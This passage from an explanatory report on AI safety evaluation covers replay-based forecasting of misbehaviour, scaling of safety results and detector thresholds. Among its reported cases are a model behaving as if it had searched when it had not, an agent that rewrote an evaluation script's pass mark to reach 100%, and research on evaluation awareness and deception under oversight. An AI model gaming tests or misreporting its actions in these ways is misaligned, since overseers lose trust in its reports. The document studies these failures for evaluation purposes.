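| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

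In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. Four others were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. Anyone using such a forecast to argue that a risk is low should therefore add a generous margin.

Replay was most useful for predicting what would change. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI also has sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, but these cover only some of the categories. In 13 comparable cases, replay was right 12 times and the difficult prompts were right seven times. However, replay was no better overall at predicting the rates themselves than assuming that GPT-5.4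 would behave exactly like its predecessor. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. The users' messages were the same in the replay as in real use, so any remaining gap between the two had to come from the artificial environment, such as differences in software or tools. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less than flaws in the environment.

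Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. In a retrospective test, an automated search would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations. Their conclusion assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search never misses one that appears ten times or more. The second assumption rests mainly on the single success with calculator hacking. At a million conversations a day, a kind of misalignment just below that rate would still occur about 28 times a day.

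The same judge labelled both sets of replies, so any kind of failure it cannot detect would be missing from both the forecast and observed rates. Agreement between the rates therefore doesn't show that either is correct.

### What replay leaves uncovered

Privacy rules and technical limits keep many conversations out of the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of all use, the overall failure rate could be as high as 20% even with no failures in the rest. The true rate is probably far lower, but confirming that would require separate tests of the excluded uses.

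Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, somewhat better than chance. Because the conversations are old and come from ChatGPT, they may work less well for other companies' models or for agents.

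Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 programming tasks by OpenAI's employees. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI has since used the approach for GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in more than 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

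User behaviour also changes. Replay checks only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. News events, seasons and new features affect what people ask. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although some of that variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments. A check in the first weeks after release may be out of date a few months later, so the company would have to keep sampling.

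Plain replay misses rare failures, as any random sample does, and Williams and colleagues suggest adding importance sampling. But if a new feature, such as access to users' bank accounts, creates a new way to fail, old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it, however many the company replays.

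## Do results from one model hold for a larger one?

A statistical method that is valid for a small model is also valid for a larger one, but the results it gave for the small model may not be. Suppose the company wants to replace its assistant with a model ten times as large. (Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Its engineers might hope to reuse four things:

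- the method, such as the formula that turns 400 conversations without a failure into an upper bound of 0.75%
- the failure rate they measured
- the detector's threshold
- a trend, such as failures becoming rarer with each larger model they have tested

The formula depends only on the number of trials and how the testers drew them, so it works for a model of any size. If 400 conversations with the larger model produce no failures, the bound is again 0.75%. But the small model's clean test puts no bound on the larger model's failure rate. The small model may have passed because it couldn't write working malicious code, while the larger one might write it in one conversation in 50. The larger model's failure rate would then be 2%, almost three times the small model's bound, even though the engineers calculated that bound correctly.

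The threshold can also fail because a larger model may produce different scores for equally harmful outputs. These scores often depend on the model's internal activations. A trend across the tested models is useful only if it continues in larger ones.

### Trends that rise, fall or stay flat

In published studies, some safety-relevant behaviours improve with model size, some worsen and some show no trend. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorted earlier findings by type of risk. Most came from two to five sizes within one family, a series of models that a developer builds by similar methods. In the Llama-3 family, undetected deception under lie-detector oversight fell from 34% at one billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. Another study found no link between size and resistance to hostile prompts within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-VL, a family that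 handles images, the rate of sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% at 7 billion parameters to 95.3% at 72 billion, while the rate of "language shortcuts" fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

The way models are trained can change how safety varies with size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with two methods. Under a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, harmful answers became much more common as size increased. Under a version that introduces the examples in stages, the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts stayed between 2% and 8%. The gap between the methods grew from 1.6 to 29 percentage points, although each result came from a single training run. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety scores for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families improved up to about four billion parameters and then levelled off. Differences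 in the later stages of training affected scores more than size did.

How harm changes with model size also depends on the task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models by trial and error in simulated settings. Harmful exploitation tended to decrease with model size in a therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but to increase with size when models advised on actions (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

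*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an example of how greater ability can create a new failure. A 20-billion-parameter model ran an evaluation script and accepted the true pass rate of 71%. A 120-billion-parameter model from the same family read the script, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until the pass rate was 100%. In the Qwen3.6 family, however, the larger model was much safer.

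For evaluation awareness, the conclusion depends on which models a study includes. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. They reported that the signal grows with size according to a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. But they left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual results and suspected contamination, and only one remaining family had more than two sizes. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same test questions and found no steady increase. In three sizes of Gemma 2, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586. In six sizes of Qwen 2.5, it rose and fell:

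| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.754 | 0.730 |

These figures measure how easily a probe can read the distinction from a model's activations, which may differ from how often the model acts on it. When Manek asked the models directly, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen was right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it had the highest AUROC in its family.

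### Forecasting a sixth model from five

Suppose someone had only the five smaller Qwen models and wanted to forecast the AUROC of the 32-billion-parameter one. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain a new result in, say, 95% of cases. The usual calculation works like this:

1. Fit a straight line to the AUROC against the logarithm of model size. The line is almost flat and gives a forecast of 0.746.
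2. Measure how far the five results scatter around the line. Their residual standard deviation, *s*, is 0.053.
3. Calculate the standard error of the forecast, where *x* is the logarithm of size, *x*₀ its value for the new model and *x̄* its average over the *n* models tested:

   *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²) = 0.053 × √(1 + 0.20 + 0.84) = 0.076.

4. Multiply by 3.18, the value for five models from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for estimating the scatter from so few results. The interval is 0.746 ± 0.243, or 0.50 to 0.99.

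The observed value of 0.730 is close to the forecast, but the interval runs from chance to nearly perfect detection, so the five models could not have supported a useful claim about the sixth in advance. With four models, the multiplier would be 4.30, and with three it would be 12.7. Two models always lie exactly on a line, which leaves no scatter for calculating an interval.

Using more prompts would barely reduce the margin, because each AUROC is already based on 400 items and the resulting sampling error accounts for only about a fifth of the variance around the line. Measuring all five models perfectly would reduce the margin from 0.24 to about 0.22. Testing ten models, two at each of the five sizes, would reduce it to about 0.15 if the scatter stayed the same, because only testing more models can show how much one model differs from another. In the terms used for correlated trials, each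 model is a cluster, so 1,600 conversations with four models provide only four observations for a trend across models.

Forecasts are more reliable when they are based on many models and don't extrapolate far beyond them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) pooled results from many model families, and its 95% intervals contained nearly all the scores of held-out models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of success rates were useful only if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), independent fits to very small models agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows uncertainty growing with the logarithm of the distance from the tested range.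 All four studied abilities or prediction error, which are easier to measure than a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

A trend can also fit well and then reverse. Suppose one kind of failure becomes rarer as models grow and another becomes more common, so that for a model with *N* billion parameters

failure rate = 1%/√*N* + 0.01% × √*N*.

Models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters would fail 1.01%, 0.52% and 0.29% of the time. On logarithmic scales, a straight line passes within 3% of all three points and predicts a rate of 0.045% at 1,000 billion parameters. The true rate would be 0.35%, almost eight times as high, because the kind of failure that grows with model size would account for most failures at that scale.

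Canale proves that if the total effort needed to correct failures is a sum of power laws, a line fitted to small models underestimates how fast that effort grows in large ones. In Canale's pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the results for two of the four risks were too uncertain to show whether the effort grows more slowly than model size.

### A threshold set on 14 models

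A threshold can fail even on the models used to set it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that detects whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measures, in standard deviations, how far apart the two groups are in the model's activations. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5. Messenger set this threshold using 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, partly so that a known modified model with a separation of 3.33 would not pass.

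Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful prompts. Two modified models passed the scan but complied with nearly all the prompts. The table compares these two models with the originals.

| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, refusals removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | 97% |

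The changes that made these models comply hardly affected the signal. Eight of the 14 models complied with at least 75% of the prompts, and the threshold caught six of them. Six out of eight gives a 95% lower confidence bound of only 40% on the detection rate. Even that is optimistic, because Messenger chose the threshold after seeing the same models.

To test the threshold more fairly, Messenger left out one model at a time and reset the threshold using the other 13. The threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, and the scanner put ten of the 14 models in the expected category. Some of the four errors were due to the categories rather than the signal. For example, the scanner flagged one Mistral model that counted as safety-trained but complied with 95% of the harmful prompts.

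A second check compares a model's activations with those of a trusted original. It caught the modified Gemma but would have missed DarkIdol. A newly trained larger model has no trusted original of the same size, and no model in the study had more than nine billion parameters. Messenger therefore recommends testing the behaviour of any model that passes the scan.

The evidence is better for forecasting how well a detector will work after engineers retrain it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted curves to results from at least three smaller models and predicted the probe error for the next size. The prediction was within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest of those models. Such forecasts can help a company decide which probe to build, but engineers still have to train the probe on the new model and set its threshold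 there.

### When a smaller model trains a larger one

In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's judgments, so it may make mistakes that the smaller one cannot recognise. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) had a three-billion-parameter Llama model judge which of two answers was better, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on its choices. They measured how many of the larger model's errors were blind-spot errors, in which it was confidently wrong while the smaller model was unsure.

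Osooli and colleagues tried four training methods on two datasets. Across the eight settings, the share of blind-spot errors had a rank correlation of 0.929 with the variance of the larger model's confidence scores. They suggest this variance as a possible early warning. Removing the most extreme setting lowered the correlation only to 0.893.

All eight settings used the same pair of model sizes, so they cannot show whether the warning would work for a step from 8 to 80 billion parameters. The worst training method also changed with the dataset. Using reinforcement learning for both models produced 45.7% blind-spot errors on one dataset but only 7.3% on the other, where a different method was worst at 16.2%. Osooli and colleagues describe the correlations as exploratory.

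### Counting the record of earlier systems

Safety engineers have long had to decide how far an older system's record applies to its replacement. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. By that rule, an older language model's record cannot count as evidence for a new model, however small the change.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, take a less strict approach. They treat development as a random draw from all the programs that a process could produce for a given task, so a good record from several similar products is evidence about the process. Each earlier product counts as one draw, however long it has run.

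Even if the company's last four models had all been acceptable, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of unacceptable models from its process would be 53%. The company would need 59 acceptable models, with no unacceptable ones, to reduce that bound to 5%. Both figures assume that the company knows each earlier model was acceptable and that the next model comes from the same process. The second assumption is doubtful if the company has changed the size, data and training method.

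Another approach starts from a belief that the new system is probably no worse than the old one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, add this belief to conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs. The company's assessors might hold these beliefs:

- they are 90% sure that the old model fails in at most one conversation in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for the new model
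- they are 95% sure that the new model's failure rate is no higher than the old one's

The new model then completes 400 conversations without a failure. The table shows the lowest confidence, under these beliefs, that its failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

| Old model's record | Confidence in the new model |
|---|---|
| Not used | 92.8% |
| 1 conversation without a failure | 92.4% |
| 2,200 conversations without a failure | 94.6% |
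| 10,000 conversations without a failure | 90.0% |
| 100,000 conversations without a failure | 0.1% |

At best, the old model's record adds less than two percentage points to confidence in the new model, and a very long record destroys that confidence. As the record grows, it becomes more likely that the old model was almost perfect. The assessors have left a 5% chance that the new model is worse, and in the least favourable case all of that 5% falls on a perfect old model followed by a new one just above the limit. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this belief unreasonable, but point out that the assessors have stated nothing that rules it out. The assessors would need further evidence that a very good old model makes a good new one more likely.

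The assessors also need to be very confident that the new model is no worse than the old one. If they were only 80% sure, using the old model's record could never raise their confidence above 92.0%, which is lower than it would be without that record.

### When "no worse than before" is credible

The claim that a new system is at least as safe as the old one is most credible when it follows from how the system was changed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only block harmful actions, the new system's failures are a subset of the old one's, whatever the old failure rate was. Fixing a known fault is weaker support, because a fix sometimes introduces another fault. A better development process is weaker still, because it may improve systems in general but not a particular product.

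A more capable model usually has only this last kind of support. It may fail on tasks that the old model could not attempt, as the agent that changed the pass mark did, so its failures need not be a subset of the old model's. The company could estimate its confidence from how often past upgrades raised the failure rate, but it would need a record of many upgrades to justify 95% confidence.

Results may also hold for some kinds of failure but not others. GPT-5.4, for example, lied about tools more often than its predecessor but helped with violent wrongdoing less often. A single belief that the new model is no worse overall would hide this difference. The company should state a separate belief for each serious harm, and drop it for any harm where the new model has gained a relevant ability.

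### What old logs show about a changed agent

For AI agents, old logs can sometimes limit the risk of a change before anyone makes it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay each recorded episode under the proposed change up to the first step where the new system would act differently. Every episode then falls into one of three groups:

- If the system would act the same way throughout, the log already shows the outcome.
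- If the change would stop the agent, the log shows the harm up to that point, provided it records when the harm happened.
- If the agent would continue differently, the log cannot show what follows. Engineers have to rerun the episode from a saved state, find enough similar cases in the log or assume the best and worst outcomes.

One test used 7,200 logged episodes to assess two new gates, which are programs that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The company running the agent would accept a harm rate of at most 25%.

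| Gate | Harm rate from the log alone | After rerunning unresolved episodes | In live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. With the reruns, the rule rejected the first gate and approved the second, as it did with the live results. The reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test would need to reach both decisions reliably.

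The effect of replacing the model is much harder to assess by replaying logs. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, although the old model reproduced all of them under the same conditions. Replay alone therefore could not rule out any harm rate for the new model, from 0% to 100%. The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not behave differently because it knows about the change. When the prompt announced a gate, the agent gave up more often than expected from the old logs.

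### Which checks to repeat

For a larger model, the company can reuse its procedures but has to collect most of the evidence again:

| Existing evidence | What to do for the larger model |
|---|---|
| Statistical formulas, definitions of failure and stopping rule | Reuse them, after checking that the trials are still independent |
| Test prompts | Reuse them if the model has not trained on them, and add prompts for new abilities and uses |
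| 400 conversations without a failure | Run the full test again |
| The judge's error rates | Measure them on the new model's answers |
| The detector's threshold and detection rate | Recalibrate the detector, then test it on separate failures from the new model |
| The unsafe control model | Train a new one from the larger model and run the whole test on it |
| Evidence that the model doesn't recognise tests | Measure it again, even if smaller models showed no sign of it |

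A smaller change may require fewer repeated tests. If the company keeps the same model and only adds a filter that blocks outputs, the old failure test remains valid as long as users and the rest of the system stay the same. If the assistant can try again after the filter blocks an output, the company also has to test the new attempts.
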